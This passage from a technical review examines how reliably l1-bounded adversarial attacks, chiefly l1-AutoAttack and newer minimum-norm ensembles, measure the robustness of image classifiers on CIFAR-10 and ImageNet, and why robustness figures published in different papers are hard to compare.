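Catastrophic overfitting also occurs under an l0 limit on the number of changed pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports both catastrophic overfitting and degraded performance when training with one-step attacks.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the choice of pixels. A bias towards sparse perturbations can't explain it, because every perturbation within an l0 limit is sparse. A one-step attack uses a single gradient to choose which few pixels to change, and it often chooses poor ones. They also find that the loss surface is more jagged in l0 training than in l1, l2 or l∞ training, so the gradient at the original image predicts the effect of a large change less accurately. Their remedy is to smooth the loss.

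In a later version of the work, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), Zhong and colleagues write that existing fast methods for l1, l2 and l∞ don't properly fix the l0 failure. Training with several radii, which is similar to enlarging the radius in Fast-EG-l1, improves the choice of pixels only to some extent. The other half of Fast-EG-l1, its dense step, can't be used because changing hundreds of pixels, even slightly, would break an l0 limit of a few dozen.

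## Does l1-AutoAttack itself overestimate robustness?

l1-AutoAttack exposed errors in earlier l1 figures, but its own figures are upper bounds too, and a stronger attack could lower them. Croce and Hein checked for this in 2021 with older attacks, and researchers have since built attacks that make the check harder to pass.

### The five older attacks

Croce and Hein combined the five older attacks from their re-tests: EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, the gradient-based boundary attack by Brendel and colleagues, and the Pointwise Attack. The table shows l1-AutoAttack's robustness figure minus the figure for these five attacks combined. A positive difference means l1-AutoAttack's figure is too high by at least that many points.

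| Classifier | ε = 12 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AMOC | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Trained with l1-APGD | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Rice and colleagues, l2 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Madaan and colleagues | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoCL (retrained) | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, l2 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, l∞ | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Carmon and colleagues | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| MSD | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| AVG | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Augustin and colleagues | −0.9 | −1.3 |
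| k-WTA | −3.3 | −5.5 |

At a radius of 12, l1-AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the five older attacks on seven classifiers, the same on one and a higher one on four. It was at most 0.7 points too high, or seven images in 1,000. At a radius of 8, its result was never higher than theirs. The older attacks also used more than twice as much computation.

l1-AutoAttack may still overestimate robustness where the difference is zero or negative, because each set of attacks may break images that the other misses. On RoCL at a radius of 12, each set leaves 151 of 1,000 images unbroken. If only 145 images survive both sets, l1-AutoAttack's figure is 0.6 points too high even though the table shows no difference.

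All five of these attacks existed before l1-AutoAttack, and Croce and Hein knew how they behaved. A tougher test would use later attacks and would need a way to tell which of them are effective.

### Scoring an attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks attacks instead of defences. It runs many gradient-based attacks on the same set of classifiers and gives each attack the same budget of queries, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the classifier. Cinà, Rony and colleagues advise testing new defences against attacks other than those normally used in the literature, because the usual attacks can overestimate robustness. l1-AutoAttack has become one of the usual attacks, so this advice now applies to it.

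The score compares each attack with the best results from the whole pool of attacks. For every image, AttackBench takes the size of the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These sizes give a curve called the attack frontier, $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$, which is the share of images that no attack in the pool can break within radius $\varepsilon$. A single attack $a$ has its own curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$, which can't lie below the frontier, and the score measures the area between the two curves.

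Let $A_a$ and $A_*$ be the areas under the two curves, from zero up to the radius $\varepsilon_{\min}$ at which the frontier reaches zero. With $\rho(0)$ for clean accuracy, the attack optimality index is

$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_*}.$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded, so such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls an attack's score on one classifier its local optimality and its average score over all the classifiers its global optimality.

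Suppose a classifier has 80% clean accuracy, the frontier reaches zero at a radius of 30, and the area under the frontier is 8. An attack whose curve has an area of 8.4 then scores (24 − 8.4)/(24 − 8), or 97.5%. The area under a curve is the average distance to the adversarial examples found, counting misclassified images as zero, so this attack's perturbations are 5% larger than necessary on average, although its score is only 2.5 points below perfect.

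The index also depends on the single hardest image, which sets $\varepsilon_{\min}$. If one image in 1,000 needed a perturbation of 60 instead of 30, the same attack would score about 99.0% without having improved. Two attacks' scores on the same classifier are easy to compare, but the difference between 98% on one classifier and 99% on another means little. A perfect score only means that no other attack in the pool did better, and the frontier is itself an upper bound on robust accuracy.

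### A newer set of attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this index to build an alternative to AutoAttack. They objected that AutoAttack gives results at only one radius at a time, doesn't measure how close it comes to the worst case, and can't be adjusted to use less compute or test more thoroughly. Their alternative uses only minimum-norm attacks, so one evaluation gives robust accuracy at every radius.

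For l1, the pool held four kinds of attack:

- ALMA, which Croce and Hein had already used in 2021.
- Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD).
- The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which searches within a radius that it shrinks after each success and expands after each failure.
- APGDmin, a new version of l1-APGD that adjusts the radius in the same way.

APGDmin keeps the exact projection and the sparse steps of l1-APGD. It chooses its first radius with a linear estimate. For example, if the correct label leads by 2 and the most influential channel cuts that lead by 0.5 per unit of change, then a change of 4 should reach the boundary between the labels. The estimate is only a starting guess, because no channel can change by 4.

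Scionis and colleagues gave each attack up to 500 steps, which used 1,000 queries. They also tried five random restarts where the attack allowed them, and nine further runs aimed at particular wrong labels. Running everything would take many queries, so they picked a subset with a greedy algorithm. It starts with no attacks and, at each stage, gives more queries to the attack where they would raise the average index most per added query. If 400 queries on one attack would add 0.8 points and 100 queries on another would add 0.3, it chooses the second, which adds 0.003 points per query against 0.002. It stops when it reaches the query limit or when more queries wouldn't raise the index.

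They chose the subset using 17 classifiers and kept 13 others for testing. The l1 results for three budgets were:

| Queries per image | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGDmin, cross-entropy loss | 1,900 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| APGDmin, DLR loss | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| PDPGD | 800 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| ALMA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the largest budget, the ensemble uses three quarters of its queries on a close relative of l1-APGD. This reflects well on Croce and Hein's attack, but it makes the ensemble a less independent check on l1-AutoAttack than it first appears, because both probably share any weakness that comes from the shape of l1-APGD's steps.

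### The results on 30 classifiers

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at an l1 radius of 12 and ten ImageNet classifiers at a radius of 40, with 1,000 images each. The table shows the classifiers most relevant here and the one with the largest gain.

| Classifier | Trained against | l1-AutoAttack | Its queries per image | Ensemble, 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
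| Jiang and colleagues | l1 | 52.0 | 5,179 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Maini and colleagues | all three norms | 41.3 | 4,195 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Augustin and colleagues | l2 | 31.0 | 3,219 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l2 | 26.2 | 2,736 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l∞ | 4.7 | 667 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet classifier with the largest gain | l∞ | 34.5 | 3,590 | 35.2 | 32.9 | 32.0 |

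*Robust accuracy in %.*

With 12,000 queries, the ensemble gave a lower robustness estimate than l1-AutoAttack on 16 of the 30 classifiers, the same estimate on four and a higher one on ten. So l1-AutoAttack overestimated robustness on at least 16 classifiers, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. The ensemble's estimate was lower by about 0.4 points on average across all 30 classifiers, and by 0.6 points on the 13 not used to choose the attacks.

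These errors are small compared with those l1-AutoAttack uncovered, including on the two classifiers trained with l1 attacks. The difference was three images in 1,000 on the classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained against l1 attacks, and ten in 1,000 on the one that Maini and colleagues trained against all three norms. The errors can still be large in relative terms when a classifier has little robustness. The robust accuracy of one l∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 9.1% to 7.8%, a loss of one robust image in seven.

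Some of the gain comes from extra computation. l1-AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so its average number of queries per image depends on the classifier and ranged from 187 to 5,179. The full ensemble had a budget of 12,000. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on only seven of the 30 classifiers, and with 8,000 on 15. Scionis and colleagues didn't give l1-AutoAttack a larger query budget, and more restarts would presumably have lowered its robust accuracy figures as well. However, an l1-AutoAttack run gives robust accuracy at one radius, while the ensemble's queries give the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius.

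The ensemble does better when the comparison covers the whole curve. l1-AutoAttack doesn't search for the smallest perturbation, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii on each classifier and joined the results with straight lines. At 12,000 queries, the ensemble's index was at least as high as l1-AutoAttack's on all 13 held-out classifiers, averaging 98.9% against 97.8%. The straight lines may slightly exaggerate the ensemble's advantage, because they run above the true curve wherever it sags between two measured points, which makes l1-AutoAttack look weaker.

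l1-AutoAttack and the ensemble both reduced an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.0% at a radius of 12, yet l1-AutoAttack's index was only 93.6%, compared with 99.2% for the ensemble. l1-AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples at smaller radii, and a test at radius 12 can't reveal those misses.

Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries also helped most under l1, where the average index on held-out classifiers improved by 1.12 points, compared with 0.73 for l2 and 0.28 for l∞. At the larger budget, the l1 index was still the lowest of the three, so running the full pool would lower some l1 figures further. By contrast, AutoAttack is hard to beat under l∞ limits, where the ensemble matched or beat it on only 13 of 30 classifiers at the usual radii.

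The ensemble's one serious gap is that it contains only gradient attacks and no black-box attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. l1-AutoAttack's black-box attack made a large difference on k-WTA. The ensemble also didn't beat l1-AutoAttack on every ordinary classifier, so it is better to run both when compute allows and combine the results.

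### A ranking without a radius

Scionis and colleagues also use the curves to rank defences. For each image they take the classifier that needs the largest perturbation to fool it, and the resulting distances define a defence frontier. The defence optimality index of classifier $f$ is the area under its own curve divided by the area under that frontier:

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{A(f)}{A_{\text{frontier}}}.$$

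Suppose that, on two images, the attacks need perturbations of 10 and 4 to fool classifier A, and 6 and 8 to fool classifier B. The frontier takes the larger value for each image, 10 and 8, which average 9. Both classifiers average 7, so both score 7/9, or 78%, although each is more robust on a different image.

On CIFAR-10 under l1 attacks, the classifier by Jiang and colleagues scored highest, at 81.9%. An l2-trained ResNet-18 scored 64.1%, and the classifier by Maini and colleagues scored 60.0%. The index ranks the top six classifiers in the same order as the ensemble's robust accuracy at a radius of 12, so the usual radius wasn't misleading for these six.

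That ResNet-18's second place is surprising. Under l1-AutoAttack, it kept 43.1% accuracy at a radius of 12, compared with the 24% to 31% that Croce and Hein measured for the l2-trained classifiers available in 2021. Evidently, l2 training can give more l1 protection than it gave those older classifiers.

A classifier's score on the index is meaningful only relative to the pool of classifiers being compared. Adding one very robust classifier raises the frontier and lowers every other classifier's score. The index also averages over all radii, so it doesn't show which of two classifiers is better against small perturbations.

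Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to reject weak defences with few queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one, because more queries can only lower its curve further. This comparison shows which defence looks better under their ensemble, but not which is more robust, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it below the new one's.

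### One classifier with two different figures

Four CIFAR-10 classifiers seem to appear in both the 2021 and the 2026 tests, so we can check whether l1-AutoAttack gives stable results. Both papers report 31.0% for the classifier by Augustin and colleagues. For the two by Engstrom and colleagues, the figures are 26.9% and 26.2% after l2 training, and 4.9% and 4.7% after l∞ training.

The fourth is harder to explain. Scionis and colleagues report 41.3% for a classifier by Maini and colleagues, while Croce and Hein had measured 46.8% for AVG and 46.5% for MSD. If the two papers used separate samples of 1,000 images, a difference of 5.2 to 5.5 points is about 2.4 standard errors. Chance could occasionally produce that, but a sample of unusually difficult images or a change in the attack should have lowered the other three figures too.

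The most likely explanation is that this is a different classifier. Scionis and colleagues say only that it was trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks, which describes AVG and MSD equally well, and Maini and colleagues trained more than one model of this kind. The l∞ results weakly support this explanation. The 2026 classifier had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual l∞ radius, whereas Maini and colleagues reported 42.5% for AVG and 48.0% for MSD, but with weaker attacks and a slightly smaller radius. Until someone identifies the model, the 41.3% shouldn't replace the older figures for AVG or MSD. The drop from 41.3% to 40.3% is unaffected, because both numbers come from the same classifier.

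### When a smaller search space gives more successes

Shirian and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence by capping the change that an attack could make to any one channel. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could never do better with the cap. If a real attack does better with the cap, its uncapped search missed some adversarial examples.

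This happened on an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier called ViT-B/16. Shirian and colleagues attacked the 800 images that it classified correctly, with an l1 budget of 20, 100 steps and a single run per image:

| Attack | Largest change per channel | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | no cap | 63.5% |
| l1-APGD | 4/255 | 67.25% |
| l1-APGD | 32/255 | 78.75% |
| SLIDE | no cap | 71.12% |
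| FMN | no cap | 76.0% |

l1-APGD fooled 122 more images with a cap of 32/255 than without one. It was the weakest of the three uncapped attacks, behind SLIDE, which it had beaten on 11 of the 12 classifiers in the 2021 tests. SLIDE optimises a different loss here, the margin between labels, which might explain part of its lead. The choice of loss can't explain why the cap helped l1-APGD, since the capped and uncapped runs used the same one. Perhaps the cap kept the search away from perturbations with a few very large changes, which may be a poor starting point on an image with 150,528 channels.

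Running the attacks more times closes some of the gap between the capped and uncapped versions. On 700 images and another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues ran l1-APGD five times and kept the result with the highest loss for each image. Its success rate rose from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255, so the difference fell from 4 points to 2. After five runs, the capped attack alone still succeeded on 18 images and the uncapped attack alone on four, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004). Keeping only the result with the highest loss may slightly understate the number of images on which at least one run succeeded.

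These tests used only l1-APGD, which is one part of l1-AutoAttack. Shirian and colleagues ran the full ensemble on one classifier, an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a budget of 4 and 1,000 correctly classified images. It fooled the classifier on 98.5% of them, compared with 96.2% for a single run of l1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN. The other parts and the extra restarts therefore succeeded on at least 23 images that the single run had missed. Nobody ran the full ensemble on ViT-B/16, where it might have succeeded on many more.

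People advertise the robustness of defended classifiers, not undefended ones. Shirian and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained classifiers with l1-APGD and SLIDE, using a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the eight pairs of classifier and attack, they picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. None of the attacks did better with that cap than without one. Other caps might have helped slightly, but no gain close to the 15 points on ViT-B/16 appeared.

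A smaller warning sign is that SLIDE, an older attack, did slightly better than l1-APGD on MSD. In single runs with a budget of 4, SLIDE fooled 12.8% of the 8,174 images that MSD classified correctly and l1-APGD fooled 12.1%, a difference of about 56 images. l1-APGD did better on the classifier that Croce and Hein trained with it (8.7% against 7.8%) and much better on the l∞-trained ImageNet classifier (20.8% against 6.0%). l1-APGD is still the better attack on most robust classifiers, but one run of it isn't a safe substitute for the ensemble.

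### Proofs instead of attacks

All of these tests can only lower a robust accuracy figure. Showing that the figure isn't too high requires proving, image by image, that no adversarial example exists within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so no future attack can reduce robust accuracy below it. If a classifier had a certified accuracy of 40% and an l1-AutoAttack figure of 50% on the same images and at the same radius, its true robust accuracy would be between 40% and 50%.

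One way to obtain a proof for a large network is randomised smoothing. It turns an existing classifier into a new one that adds random noise to an image many times, lets the old classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise on each channel is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The noisy copies of image $x$ then fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$, and the noisy copies of an altered image $x + \delta$ fill the same cube shifted by $\delta$. As long as no channel shifts by more than $2\lambda$, the share of the first cube that lies outside the second is

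$$1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

The old classifier treats a noisy image the same way whichever cube it came from, so only the part outside the overlap can change the vote. If the winning label has a probability $p$ above one half, an attacker has to reduce it by at least $p - \tfrac12$ to change the result. The smoothed classifier's answer is therefore safe against every perturbation with

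$$\|\delta\|_1 < \lambda\,(2p - 1).$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed radius is 1.6. In practice the classifier estimates $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee usually has a small, known chance of error.

Yang and colleagues (2020) and Levine and Feizi (2021) developed l1 certificates based on smoothing. The proof above allows shifts that would take pixel values below 0 or above 1, which a real attacker can't use. Voráček and Hein (2023) tightened smoothing-based certificates by taking these pixel limits into account.

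The formula also shows why a radius of 12 is so hard to certify. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, $\lambda$ has to be larger than 12, so the method must add noise of up to 12 in either direction to channels whose values lie between 0 and 1. This leaves very little of the image intact. Certificates are much easier to obtain at small radii, but those give no information about robustness at 12.

A more basic obstacle for the classifiers in the earlier sections is that a smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Smoothing MSD, for instance, would produce a different classifier with its own clean accuracy and response to attacks, and a proof about it would not give a lower bound on MSD's own robust accuracy. MSD's 46.5% could therefore in principle still be far too high. But attacks using quite different methods on the same images repeatedly give robust accuracies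 within about a point of one another on classifiers trained to resist l1 attacks, which suggests that it isn't.

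## Comparing l1 figures from different papers

Strong attacks give very similar results on the classifiers that someone has re-tested, but many l1 figures come only from the original papers. Readers who want to know which defence works best have to compare those figures, even though each may come from a different attack. Croce and Hein re-tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers that also have published figures at a radius of 12, so we can check a comparison of the published figures against the re-tests.

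### Two rankings of the same five classifiers

| Classifier | Published figure (%) | Rank | l1-AutoAttack (%) | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL (retrained for the re-test) | 81.18 | 1 | 15.1 | 4 | 66.1 |
| AMOC | 59.63 | 2 | 7.6 | 5 | 52.0 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 3 | 51.9 | 1 | 3.1 |
| AVG | 54.0 | 4 | 46.8 | 2 | 7.2 |
| MSD | 53.0 | 5 | 46.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

Under l1-AutoAttack, the lowest-scoring of the three classifiers trained against several norms is 31.4 points ahead of RoCL, whereas in the published figures, contrastive learning with l∞ attacks appears to protect a classifier from l1 attacks better than training on l1 attacks does. The ranking also reverses if we leave out RoCL, the retrained model, because AMOC still falls from first place to last.

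The order changes in six of the ten possible pairs of classifiers, namely those with one contrastive classifier and one trained against several norms.

The overestimates in this table vary by 63 points, while the l1-AutoAttack figures vary by 44. Ranking the five classifiers by published figure therefore mostly ranks them by how weak their original tests were. Anyone who searches the literature for the highest l1 figure may likewise find a weakly tested classifier instead of a robust one, because using a weak attack is one of the easiest ways to get a high figure.

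### When a shared attack keeps the order

A weak attack does less harm to a comparison if every classifier faces the same one. Suppose l1-AutoAttack gives classifiers A and B the figures $R_A$ and $R_B$, and a weaker attack overestimates them by $o_A$ and $o_B$. If A is the more robust, the weaker attack keeps it ahead as long as

$$R_A - R_B > o_B - o_A .$$

Overestimates in two papers' l1 figures can reverse the ranking of their classifiers only if the overestimates differ by more than the true gap in robustness between the classifiers. If both figures are too high by the same amount, however large, the difference between them is still correct.

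Croce and Hein ran several older attacks on all 12 of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which form 66 pairs. The table compares each attack's results with those of l1-AutoAttack at a radius of 12.

| Attack used on all 12 classifiers | Figures too high by (points) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, ten runs | 3.2 to 10.5 | 1 |
| SLIDE, one run | 4.2 to 17.8 | 1 |
| EAD, long run | 2.6 to 17.9 | 3 |
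| ALMA, long run | 1.1 to 58.1 | 9 |
| SLIDE, one run, 307 channels per step | 5.4 to 56.1 | 19 |

With ten runs, SLIDE gives figures that are all too high, but it ranks the classifiers correctly except for one pair. It puts AMOC (13.9%) just ahead of the classifier by Carmon and colleagues (13.6%), whereas l1-AutoAttack gives 7.6% for AMOC and 8.3% for the other. The gap between the two is at most seven images in 1,000 under either attack.

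SLIDE's ranking was also partly luck. Its overestimates differ by up to 7.3 points, so it could misorder two classifiers nearly that far apart. For example, the set happened not to include a classifier with 38% under l1-AutoAttack and an overestimate of 3.2 points. SLIDE would have given that classifier 41.2%, just below the l2-trained classifier by Augustin and colleagues, which has 41.5% under SLIDE but only 31.0% under l1-AutoAttack.

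ALMA's results are closer than SLIDE's to those of l1-AutoAttack on all four classifiers whose training included l1 attacks, but its ranking is much worse. It puts k-winners-take-all first, with 75.0% robust accuracy, ahead of seven classifiers that are more robust under l1-AutoAttack. Without k-winners-take-all, ALMA would misorder only two pairs, each less than a percentage point apart. A shared attack can therefore work well on most classifiers and still rank the wrong one first if a single classifier has masked gradients.

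The last row of the table shows results from an attack that is badly set up for almost every classifier. Under SLIDE with 307 channels per step, the classifier by Augustin and colleagues ranks first, and the one that Croce and Hein trained against l1 attacks ranks only fourth. Eleven of the 12 figures lie between 58.2% and 74.1%, so real differences of up to 55 points have nearly disappeared.

Using attacks with the same name isn't enough to make figures comparable either. The results in the RoCL, AMOC, AVG and MSD papers all came mainly from an attack called PGD. SLIDE is also a version of PGD, and changing the number of channels it alters per step can reproduce the false ranking. AMOC has 58.2% accuracy with 307 channels per step, and MSD has 53.2% with the default 31. That puts AMOC 5.0 points ahead, close to its 6.6-point lead in the published figures. When the setting is the same for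 both classifiers, MSD leads by 4.0 points with 307 channels and by 35.0 with 31.

### Why no fixed correction works

Subtracting a typical overestimate from old l1 figures would not change their order. The average overestimate for the five published figures is 27 points, and subtracting that from each would leave RoCL at about 54% and MSD at 26%. Scaling every figure down by the same percentage would also keep the order. Any rule that uses only the published figure, and gives higher results for higher figures, would keep RoCL above MSD.

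A separate correction for each attack would still leave errors, because the overestimate also depends on the classifier. With ten runs, SLIDE overestimates robust accuracy by 5.3 points on average. Subtracting this puts the classifier by Augustin and colleagues at 36.2%, which is 5.2 points above its l1-AutoAttack figure, and the one by Madaan and colleagues at 49.8%, which is 2.1 points below its l1-AutoAttack figure.

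Sorting classifiers by type doesn't solve the problem. Augustin et al. and Engstrom et al. each trained a ResNet-50 against l2 attacks, yet SLIDE overestimates the l1 robustness of the first model by 10.5 points and that of the second by only 3.7.

A corrected figure is also no longer an upper bound. It may be above or below the true value, and the only way to tell is to run a better attack, which would make the correction unnecessary.

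### What has to match

**Radius.** A classifier's robust accuracy can change a lot with the radius, and there is no standard conversion. When the radius rose from 8 to 12, accuracy under l1-AutoAttack fell by between 5.5 points (k-winners-take-all) and 19.7 points (the classifier by Augustin and colleagues). MSD has higher robust accuracy than the Augustin classifier at both radii, but comparing MSD's 46.5% at a radius of 12 with the Augustin classifier's 50.7% at a radius of 8 would suggest the opposite.

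Papers use different l1 radii. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used 8 and 12, with a smaller test at 16, while Shirian and colleagues mainly used 4. On ImageNet, the main radii were 60 for Croce and Hein, 40 for Scionis and colleagues, and 20 for Shirian and colleagues. Croce and Hein report 4.4% accuracy at 60 for an l∞-trained ImageNet classifier by Engstrom and colleagues, and Scionis and colleagues report 6.8% at 40 for what appears to be the same classifier. A reader who overlooked the radii could mistake this difference for a disagreement between the tests.

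l1 radii are comparable only when they use the same pixel scale. A radius of 12 on the 0-to-1 scale is 3,060 on the 0-to-255 scale. Shirian and colleagues also tested one ImageNet classifier at a budget of 255 on the 0-to-1 scale, which could be mistaken for a value on the 0-to-255 scale. Budgets can also be misread when a network rescales pixels by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Shirian and colleagues put this step inside the classifier, so their budgets apply to ordinary pixel values. If an attack worked on the rescaled values instead, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a nominal budget of 12 would allow changes that add up to only 3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

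Attacks that clip to the box of valid pixel values and attacks that use the exact projection both return valid images, so their figures are upper bounds on the same quantity. An attack that ignores the box can fool a classifier with pixel values that no image can have, which may make its figure too low.

Shirian and colleagues report the share of correctly classified images on which an attack succeeds. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of those attacks that fail. MSD classified 8,174 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and one run of l1-APGD with a budget of 4 succeeded on 12.14% of those. Its robust accuracy in that test was 0.8174 × 0.8786, or 71.8%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 87.9%, which is higher than MSD's clean accuracy of 81.7%.

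**Test images.** Classifiers should be tested on the same images, because some images are easier than others. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, RobustBench's public ranking of robust classifiers, gives the clean accuracy of five classifiers that Croce and Hein took from RobustBench's library. On Croce and Hein's 1,000 images, the five scored 0.0 to 1.7 points higher than in the ranking, and 0.7 points higher on average. RobustBench prints two decimal places, which suggests that it used the full test set of 10,000. The 1,000 images therefore seem slightly easier than the full set. This doesn't affect comparisons between classifiers tested on the 1,000 images, but it could favour those classifiers over others tested on the full set.

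Comparing clean accuracy is a quick way to check whether two papers used the same trained network, or checkpoint. For a classifier with about 82% clean accuracy, the standard error on a sample of 1,000 images is 1.2 points. The retrained RoCL's clean accuracy is nearly eight standard errors below the original's, so chance can't explain the gap.

Even a careful paper can leave it unclear which network was tested. Croce and Hein list the classifier by Madaan and colleagues as a WideResNet-28-10, but an early version of the Madaan paper describes training a ResNet-18. If Croce and Hein's entry is right, the larger network may explain part of the Madaan classifier's 5.1-point lead over AVG, which is a ResNet-18.

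Architecture and training data need to match when the question is which training method is better, but not when someone is just choosing a classifier to use. Augustin and colleagues used extra unlabelled images, as did Carmon and colleagues. The Augustin classifier is 4.1 points ahead of the l2-trained one by Engstrom and colleagues, which has the same architecture but used no extra data, so the lead could come from the method, the data or both. AVG, MSD and the classifier that Croce and Hein trained with l1-APGD allow a fairer comparison of training methods, since all three are ResNet-18s of the same type.

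**Attack budget.** Figures are comparable only if the attacks also used the same amount of computation. One run of SLIDE gives the Augustin classifier 48.8% robust accuracy, which would put it ahead of MSD's 46.5% under l1-AutoAttack. A figure can also mislead if the paper names only "APGD" as the attack, since a single run of l1-APGD gives the Augustin classifier 37.1%, 6.1 points more than the full l1-AutoAttack ensemble does.

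### How much 1,000 images can show

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty, because 1,000 images are only a sample. If a classifier resists a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

for a robust accuracy near 47%. That is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 3 points either way. With 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

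AVG has 46.8% robust accuracy and MSD has 46.5%, a difference of three images out of 1,000. If the two figures came from separate samples, the difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points. Croce and Hein used the same images for both, so the standard error depends on how many images only one of the two classifiers classifies correctly under attack. If there are $b$ such images for AVG and $c$ for MSD, then $b - c = 3$, and the standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/1000$. For example, if $b = 77$ and $c = 74$, it would be 1.2 points, four times the difference.

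Croce and Hein don't give $b$ and $c$, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The best case for AVG is that it resists the attack on three images where MSD fails, with no images where the reverse happens. If the two were equally robust, the same classifier would still do better on all three images one time in four. Any other possible values of $b$ and $c$ would be weaker evidence. The order of AVG and MSD in the second ranking is therefore not good evidence that either is more robust. At a radius of 16, MSD is ahead by 2.0 points after a single run of l1-APGD.

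The classifier by Madaan and colleagues beats AVG by 5.1 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. The lead would be 2.3 standard errors even if the two classifiers' results on each image were independent. They probably resist attacks on many of the same images, which makes the evidence stronger.

These calculations cover only the sampling error from the choice of images. They don't account for adversarial examples that the attack missed, and testing more images with the same attack wouldn't reveal those. A figure of 81.18% from 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it can still be off by more than that if the attack was too weak.

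### What papers do now

A shared public ranking would remove most of these problems, and RobustBench has provided one for l∞ and l2 since 2020. It runs AutoAttack on every classifier but lists the result from a paper's own test if that is lower, even when the difference is tiny (65.87% rather than 65.88% for the leading l∞ entry in an early version). An l1 ranking with the same rule would list Croce and Hein's classifier at 59.7%, the result from the older attacks, rather than l1-AutoAttack's 60.3%.

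The early site announced plans to add other kinds of attack, but in July 2026 Scionis and colleagues still described its norm-based rankings as covering only l2 and l∞. Their statement that existing benchmarks didn't cover robustness to sparse changes is slightly too strong, since MultiRobustBench includes l1 among nine attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, each at 20 strengths. But MultiRobustBench ranks classifiers by their average or worst performance across all the attacks, so it has no separate l1 ranking. The closest thing to an l1 ranking is the set of l1 results that Scionis and colleagues published for their own 30 classifiers.

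Without a common ranking, each paper chooses its own l1 test. *Auto-ART* (2026), which introduces a tool for automated robustness testing, used EAD as its only l1 attack. Three papers from 2026 show the range:

| Paper | l1 attacks | CIFAR-10 radii | ImageNet radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auto-ART* | EAD | 1, 3, 5, 10 | – |
| Scionis and colleagues | l1-AutoAttack and their own ensemble | 12 | 40 |
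| Shirian and colleagues | single runs of l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN | 2, 4, 12 | 10, 20, 255 |

No two of these papers use the same ImageNet radius. On CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues and Shirian and colleagues both use a radius of 12, but Shirian and colleagues use it only for two adversarially trained classifiers. They were comparing versions of the same attack rather than ranking defences, so single runs suited that purpose better than they would suit a robustness claim.

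The choice of EAD in *Auto-ART* is harder to defend. The tool's evaluation covers ten classifiers from RobustBench's l∞ ranking, and EAD is a weak attack on l∞-trained classifiers. For the four ordinary ones in Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy at a radius of 8 was 8.6 to 16.7 points higher under a long run of EAD than under l1-AutoAttack. At a radius of 12, the classifier by Carmon and colleagues scored higher than RoCL under EAD but 6.8 points lower under l1-AutoAttack. One aim of *Auto-ART* is to expose a classifier's worst result across several norms, which a weak l1 attack can hide.

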